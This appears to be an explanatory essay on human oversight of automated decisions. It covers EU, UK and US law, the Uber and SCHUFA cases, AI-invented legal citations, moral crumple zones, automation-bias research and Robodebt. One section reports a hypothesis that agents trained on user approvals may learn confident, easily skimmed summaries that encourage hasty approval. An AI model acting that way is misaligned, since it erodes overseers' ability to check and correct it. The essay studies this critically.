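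Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few days earlier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the duties partly because developers still lacked the technical standards they need to show compliance.

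A stand-alone system that is on the EU market before December 2027 will come under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. If the retailer buys a hiring tool in early 2027 and the supplier never makes a substantial change, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to it. This exemption is unlikely to last if the supplier keeps replacing the underlying model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

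### Taking part in a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects their legal position or has a similarly significant effect. Refusing someone credit is a standard example.

An organisation may automate the decision only if that is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, explain their view and contest the result.

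In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm whatever the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

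The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the lender would be responsible for the decision but couldn't explain the score, while the agency could explain it but would have no duties under Article 22. The court also read the article as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects.

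The court set no percentage for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If a bank's employees turn down 97 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, their involvement at the end of the process probably doesn't make the decision theirs. If they read payslips and approve 40 of the 100, the bank has a much better argument that the employees decided.

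### Uber's suspended drivers

Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that the software also permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

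Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It says that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

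Even in Uber's version of events, software could suspend a driver before anyone looked at the case. Uber can reverse a suspension in seconds, which would normally favour reviewing it afterwards. But a driver locked out on a Friday night loses that night's fares even if the account is later reopened. The suspension becomes irreversible for the driver much earlier than for Uber, and the Dutch authority judged the decision by its effect on the driver.

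The decisions in this case counted as automated because no human intervened at all, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint. The case therefore doesn't establish how much human involvement would have been enough. It would have been harder to decide if an employee had glanced at each suspension.

### The UK's new test

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has allowed organisations to make significant decisions without human involvement in many more circumstances, provided they put safeguards in place. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

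The old kind of restriction still applies to decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation can automate these decisions only with the person's explicit consent, or if a contract or a law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest.

For other significant decisions, the organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) adds that the organisation must act on a challenge within a month, or three months if the request is complex.

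These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, so the ICO has proposed a test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
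- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant facts behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Checking a sample isn't enough, because nobody takes part in the decisions outside it. Designing the system or typing in the data isn't enough either.

This affects organisations that reduce review in stages. When the retailer goes from checking all 100 large refunds a day to checking a random 20, the change mainly affects cost and error rates. If an employer did the same with 100 job applications, the other 80 would become solely automated decisions under the ICO's test, and the employer would need the safeguards in place that day. The sample would still be a useful audit, but it wouldn't count as human involvement in the other 80.

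The legal test is already in force, but the ICO's five criteria are still in draft and could change. The regulator published the draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. Its list of guidance in development gave winter 2026 for the final version, and its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

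### What the regulator found among employers

Employers often believe a person is making the decision when the software is. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires.

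Problems with human review in hiring usually involved the rejected candidates. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she reads the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button for each one.

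So one hiring round can contain both kinds of decision. The manager weighs the answers of the person she hires, but the software has in effect decided about the person with the lowest score. A recruiter who approves a shortlist of 20 from 1,000 applicants may have thought carefully about those 20 without considering the other 980 at all.

The ICO relied on employers who volunteered to talk, and it neither audited them nor examined what happened to candidates, so its findings can't show how common the problem is. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep a person involved. The ICO's findings cast doubt on the figure, because the survey depends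 on businesses classifying their own systems correctly, and most of the employers who spoke to the ICO seem to have got this wrong.

An employer may use a simple screening question, such as whether applicants have the right to work in the UK, to automatically reject everyone who answers no. The ICO's *Key findings* explains that this outcome isn't a "decision" for these purposes, because the software only enforces a fixed rule set by a person and doesn't evaluate the applicant. Formal verification also suits this kind of rule, so the legal and technical boundaries happen to be close here.

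### Two ways to handle the rejected applicants

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 applications for 20 warehouse jobs in the UK. A fixed rule removes 100 people who don't have the right to work. An AI tool labels 150 of the rest green, 250 amber and 500 red. Reading an application properly takes five minutes.

The manager reads the green and amber applications, which takes about 33 hours. She then spends five seconds on each of the 500 red ones, or about 42 minutes in total. This second review is nearly worthless because five seconds is too short for her to notice many mistakes, and the rejections are still subject to the rules on automated decisions.

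The retailer has two lawful choices. It can have her read all the red applications before anyone is rejected, which takes another 42 hours. Or it can accept that the software is rejecting these people, tell each of them what the software decided and why, and offer a review by a person. If one in ten asks for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 12.5 hours in total.

The ICO calls a person's part in making a decision "human involvement" and a review that someone requests afterwards "human intervention". Only involvement before the decision takes effect keeps it from being solely automated, even if a later review is just as careful.

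Review on request takes fewer hours mainly because most people don't ask for it. If an applicant assumes the tool was right, or has already found another job, no person ever reads the application. In the EU, the retailer would usually have to choose the 42-hour option, because it is hard to argue that rejecting applicants by computer is necessary for a contract, and applicants who fear losing the job can't easily give free consent.

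Sometimes it is only practical for a person to review a decision after it takes effect. The ICO lists freezing a bank account for suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. If the bank waited for an employee to approve the freeze, the money might be gone. British law allows the bank to freeze the account first, as long as the customer can quickly get a person to reconsider the decision.

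Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody requests it.

Most of the retailer's refund decisions probably fall outside these rules, since losing $60 doesn't significantly affect most people. But wrongly refusing a $900 refund could seriously affect a customer who is short of money. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't tell which people a decision will seriously affect. The retailer already lets customers appeal to a person. If 5 percent of its 3,000 daily refusals lead to an appeal, reviewing the appeals takes 7.5 hours a day, compared with 150 hours to review every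 refusal in advance. The reviewer has to see the original evidence, consider anything the customer adds and be free to grant the refund.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, but some states are introducing their own rules. The table compares California and Colorado with the EU and the UK.

| | When do the rules apply? | What can the person affected obtain? | Start date |
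|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Software alone makes a significant decision, or produces a score on which someone else draws strongly | Protection from the decision unless an exception applies | May 2018 |
| UK | Nobody is meaningfully involved in a significant decision | An explanation and a review by a person | February 2026 |
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Notice and, in many cases, a choice to opt out or an appeal to a person | 1 January 2027 |
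| Colorado | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, correction of wrong data and, in some cases, a review by a person | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

The rules California's privacy regulator adopted in 2025 cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. As in the UK, a business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A bank employee who can see only a score and an "approve" button would not meet these requirements.

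In California, a business that uses automated decisions must usually let people opt out beforehand, unless it lets them appeal the result to a person who has the power to overturn it. Some hiring tools have a separate exception from the opt-out requirement.

Colorado's law reaches further in one respect, because it still covers a decision that involves a person if the technology materially influenced the outcome. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* explains that the law covers output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, including scores and rankings. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. A program that sorts applications by date should therefore fall outside the law, while one that puts the most promising first is probably covered.

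Colorado had passed a stricter AI law in 2024 and later postponed its start to 30 June 2026. The governor signed a replacement in May 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises it for exempting many of the industries most likely to use these tools and for letting only the state's attorney general enforce it, which means a rejected applicant can't sue under it.

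### When a professional has to sign

A signature can carry a legal duty under rules that aren't specific to AI. When a lawyer signs a filing in a US federal court, even one written by a language model, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats the signature as a statement that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing.

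Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have signed filings that cite them. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions from around the world about invented citations and similar AI errors. By November 2025 it had passed 500 cases and was growing by a few a day. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, so the total overstates how often lawyers make these errors.

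In February 2026, in Fletcher v. Experian, a US federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for using AI to draft much of a brief and not checking it. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama had imposed harsher penalties, removing three lawyers from a prison case and publicly reprimanding them. One of them had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft without checking that they were real. The other two hadn't written the false citations, but their names were on the filings.

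The Alabama case also shows that citations have to be checked after the last edit and before filing. If a lawyer checks every citation in a draft on Monday, that check doesn't cover what a colleague adds on Tuesday. Software can do part of the work by looking up each citation in a legal database and rejecting any that don't exist. A lawyer then has to read the remaining cases, because a real case may not support the argument.

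Some US states have created a similar duty for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Software can help them decide. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each of these denials individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

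Arizona's wording addresses the risk that a doctor will sign a denial without reading anything. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that its reviews took place after patients had received care. A law that required only a doctor's signature would have changed little. The Cigna case doesn't show whether the stricter wording leads to better decisions, or who bears the blame if a doctor signs a wrong one.

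These laws require human sign-off on refusals and generally leave approvals to the software. The retailer, which loses money on wrong payments but not on wrong refusals, did the opposite. An insurer has the same financial incentive, but a patient wrongly refused an operation can lose much more than $60.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 treatment requests a day, and its software can approve 850 under fixed criteria. The other 150 go to a clinician before anyone writes to the patient. At ten minutes each, they take 25 hours of clinician time a day, compared with 167 hours for reviewing every request. In Texas, a cautious insurer would send the 150 cases as "not approved automatically", without a recommendation to refuse. The clinician would have to start from the patient's records because there would be no suggested answer to confirm.

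## Who answers for an error that passed every check?

If an insurer wrongly refuses treatment, the only name the patient finds on the letter is that of the clinician who signed it. The clinician took on a legal duty by signing, but she may have had little influence over the decision. Managers chose the criteria, a supplier built the software, and somebody else decided which records she saw.

Adding gates can make it harder to say who is responsible for an error. Each gate gives everybody more confidence in the decision and adds another person who can plausibly blame someone else.

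### One wrong policy and four gates

Suppose the retailer decides that customers must report damage within 14 days of delivery. The engineer who writes the rule mistakenly counts from the order date. A customer whose lamp takes 16 days to arrive has missed the deadline before it arrives. The rule wrongly refuses 200 claims a day, worth $60 each, and it passes all four gates.

| Gate | What its owner checked | What its owner took for granted |
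|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The code refuses every damage claim made more than 14 days after the order date | The specification matched the policy |
| Legal sign-off | The finance director read a summary: "14-day limit, formally verified" | The engineers had checked the dates |
| Monitoring | Refusals rose from 30 to 32 percent, too little to set off the alarm | The auditors would notice wrong refusals |
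| Human review | On appeal, an employee confirmed that the claim was past the limit on her screen | Somebody senior had approved the rule |

The finance director took "formally verified" to mean "correct", but the specification already contained the mistake. The auditors compared each refusal with the rule, so they recorded no errors.

If each gate independently caught 80 percent of errors, only 16 errors in 10,000 would get past all four (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016). This estimate doesn't apply to this error, because nobody at any gate compared the rule with the original policy.

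After 60 days the retailer has wrongly kept $720,000 from 12,000 customers, and a newspaper asks who approved the refusals. Five percent of those customers appealed, and the employee confirmed all 600 refusals. Her name is beside them in the log, which makes her the easiest person to blame, even though she had three minutes for each appeal, no delivery date on her screen and no authority to change the rule.

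Tony Bader, a technology executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a signature identifies who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. By the time a person approves it, an AI system may have ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person in the employee's position a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

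One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

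American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Officially, the autopilot hadn't malfunctioned, because under its certification an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can be blamed under that certification.

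The pilots did make serious mistakes, and Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects to explanations that stop at the last person to touch the controls.

She sees the same pattern in the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver shared some of the blame because she had been looking down, possibly at a video. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

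Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators had no way to see the fault. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already traced the problem to the manufacturer. Elish thinks misplaced blame is most likely right after a highly publicised accident. The retailer should therefore trace the refund error to the wrong date before it tells the newspaper that an employee was at fault.

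### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the required oversight. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, which creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility.

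Green gives the example of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in the case of Eric Loomis. The court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, if the score didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court didn't require evidence that the warnings would help a judge recognise a bad score.

Green also discusses Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. That was partly fair, but it drew attention away from the leaders who had chosen to use the technology.

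He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The retailer could apply the first part of this proposal to its appeals by planting wrong refusals among the employee's practice cases before launch. She would review them on the same screen and under the same time limit as real appeals. If she misses most of them, the retailer shouldn't present her as a safeguard. A test with planted errors covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, so this one would have missed the late-parcel error unless it included a late parcel.

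A drawback of Green's proposal is that an agency whose oversight fails the test might go back to unaided officials who make even more mistakes. Nobody ever required proof that those officials were reliable. A fair test would measure both the overseen system and the unaided officials. The proposal's main strength is that it puts the burden on the people who choose the system and can pay to improve it.

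### How agents may weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Green. They argue in their August 2026 position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents make their users worse at oversight.

Someone using an agent wants to finish a task, but she must also judge whether each action is safe, follow a changing plan and foresee the consequences. The agent presents its work in a form that suits the software better than it suits her. She starts taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, and her skills fade, as Bainbridge warned. Developers tell users to double-check the results but give them almost no means of doing so.

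Training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's hasty approvals count as much as careful ones. The next version of the agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would encourage more hasty approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while its plan is still running. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that a tired person may not read them and that an explanation can be wrong. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and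 that systems trained on human approval depend on the judgement of the same weakened overseers.

The evidence that people lose these abilities is still early. It includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is different from approving an agent's actions. The training loop is a hypothesis. The complaint that users lack the means to check is better supported, since some have approved commands after seeing prompts that didn't show what those commands would do. An employer who buys such a tool and then disciplines the person who clicked "approve" is punishing that person for a design fault.

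### The case for a named decider

Having a named person make the decision can be worthwhile even if that person catches few errors, because someone who has lost money, a job or medical care needs a person to question. The affected person may want to know the reason for the decision, add a fact that the system lacked or argue that the rule itself is unfair. Software that can only reapply the rule will return the same decision.

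For example, none of the four gates checked for the late-parcel error, but any affected customer could have explained it in one sentence, such as "The lamp arrived on day 16." An employee who catches only 10 percent of errors on her own could understand that sentence and correct the refusal, if she had the authority. Her low catch rate is a poor guide to how well she would handle an appeal.

A named decision-maker also has a reason to be careful. A finance director who knows she will have to explain the policy to a regulator is more likely to ask what "formally verified" covered than anyone would be if responsibility belonged to "the process".

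Elish accepts part of this argument. She thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because holding a machine accountable doesn't serve justice in the same way. Green also recognises the value of human discretion and due process, and would reduce frontline staff's accountability rather than abolish it. Their criticisms apply to blaming people who lacked control, not to having a person in charge.

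### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

The evidence that accountability makes people more careful is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave wrong information. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

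The researchers looked for this second pattern only after the experiment, so it doesn't prove that feeling accountable caused the better checking. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick and colleagues, 1996) tested social accountability in two groups of participants. Social accountability is the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. This paper too emphasised whether people felt accountable.

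Imposed accountability has worked better with students. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. The aid was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

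What people are accountable for also seems to matter. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins cites the experiment in a university thesis, but notes that little of the research on accountability involves automation. If the retailer judges its employee by how many appeals she closes in an hour, she is accountable for speed and may check less.

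The studies are small and old, and their tasks lasted hours, not months. In most of them, people expected to explain their performance soon afterwards. The experiments didn't test the much weaker form of accountability in which an employee's name goes in a log that nobody reads until something goes wrong.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no AI, sent welfare recipients debt notices based on an unlawful calculation. A royal commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the scheme's fixed business rules as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

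The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. When the two didn't match, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned $26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits with no earnings. Averaging made it look as if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, so she appeared to owe money for the months when she had correctly reported no income.

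Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They could look for payslips or contact an employer. The automated scheme left recipients to explain the mismatch online, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and could use the average if they didn't. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

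Obtaining the student's payslips would have shown an officer that she owed nothing, but merely confirming the computer's average would not have. Averaging was an unlawful basis for a debt whether a person or a computer did the calculation, so the scheme also needed someone with the authority to stop it on legal grounds.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

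Several outside bodies could have intervened. The commission named the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Office of Legal Services Coordination, the information commissioner and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and found that none had presented "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance", as quoted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Tribunal members did reject income averaging in many individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. These decisions helped the people who appealed, but the department kept using the method until 2019, when the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

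The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in 2023. In March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department as they prepared a submission to Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. The other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

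The anti-corruption commission didn't refer either official for prosecution. The Kyabram Free Press article *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that there was too little admissible evidence, partly because a criminal court couldn't use key admissions from the investigation. The commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

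Both findings of corruption concern misleading the people responsible for a check. Cabinet relied on a submission prepared by officials, and the Ombudsman relied partly on information from the departments it was investigating. Adding another reviewer who relied on the same officials might not have helped. The royal commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and creating a body to monitor and audit such systems.

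### What makes an approver answerable

Five changes would make the retailer's appeals employee answerable in practice.

She needs the authority to pay a claim that the rule rejects and to pause the rule if several customers report the same problem. Bader warns that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers must defend every departure from an algorithm's recommendation. With about ten late-parcel appeals a day, she could have raised the alarm on the first day, when the wrong refusals amounted to $12,000.

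She also needs time to use that authority. The retailer receives about 160 appeals a day. Reviewing them takes eight hours at three minutes each, or 40 hours at 15 minutes each. If the retailer won't pay for the longer reviews, it can give her fewer cases, but it can't fairly hold her to the standard of a 15-minute review if she has only three minutes for each.

The employee needs information that doesn't come from the AI. She needs the courier's delivery record and the original policy, not just a message that the claim is past the limit. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that doctors need both the competence to judge an AI's output and independence from it.

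The retailer should log the evidence on her screen, the version of the rule, the time she had and her reason, as well as what she clicked. An investigator can then tell whether she ignored the delivery date or was never shown it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that companies can turn such records into workplace surveillance and use them to evaluate performance. The retailer should limit who can see them and use them mainly to find out why errors got through.

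Finally, one named manager should own the whole chain, from the written policy to the customer's refund. The people at each gate still answer for their own work, but she answers for any error that none of them was responsible for catching. She needs the power to stop the agent and a budget to fix it. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to anyone who benefits from approval, so her bonus shouldn't rise when the retailer pays fewer refunds.

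Before launch, the manager should run complete cases through the chain and compare the results with answers that somebody worked out from the policy alone. For example, suppose a customer orders a lamp on 1 March, receives it broken on 17 March and reports it the next day. The retailer owes her $60 under the policy, but the agent would refuse the claim. The manager would then find the wrong date before it affected a real customer.
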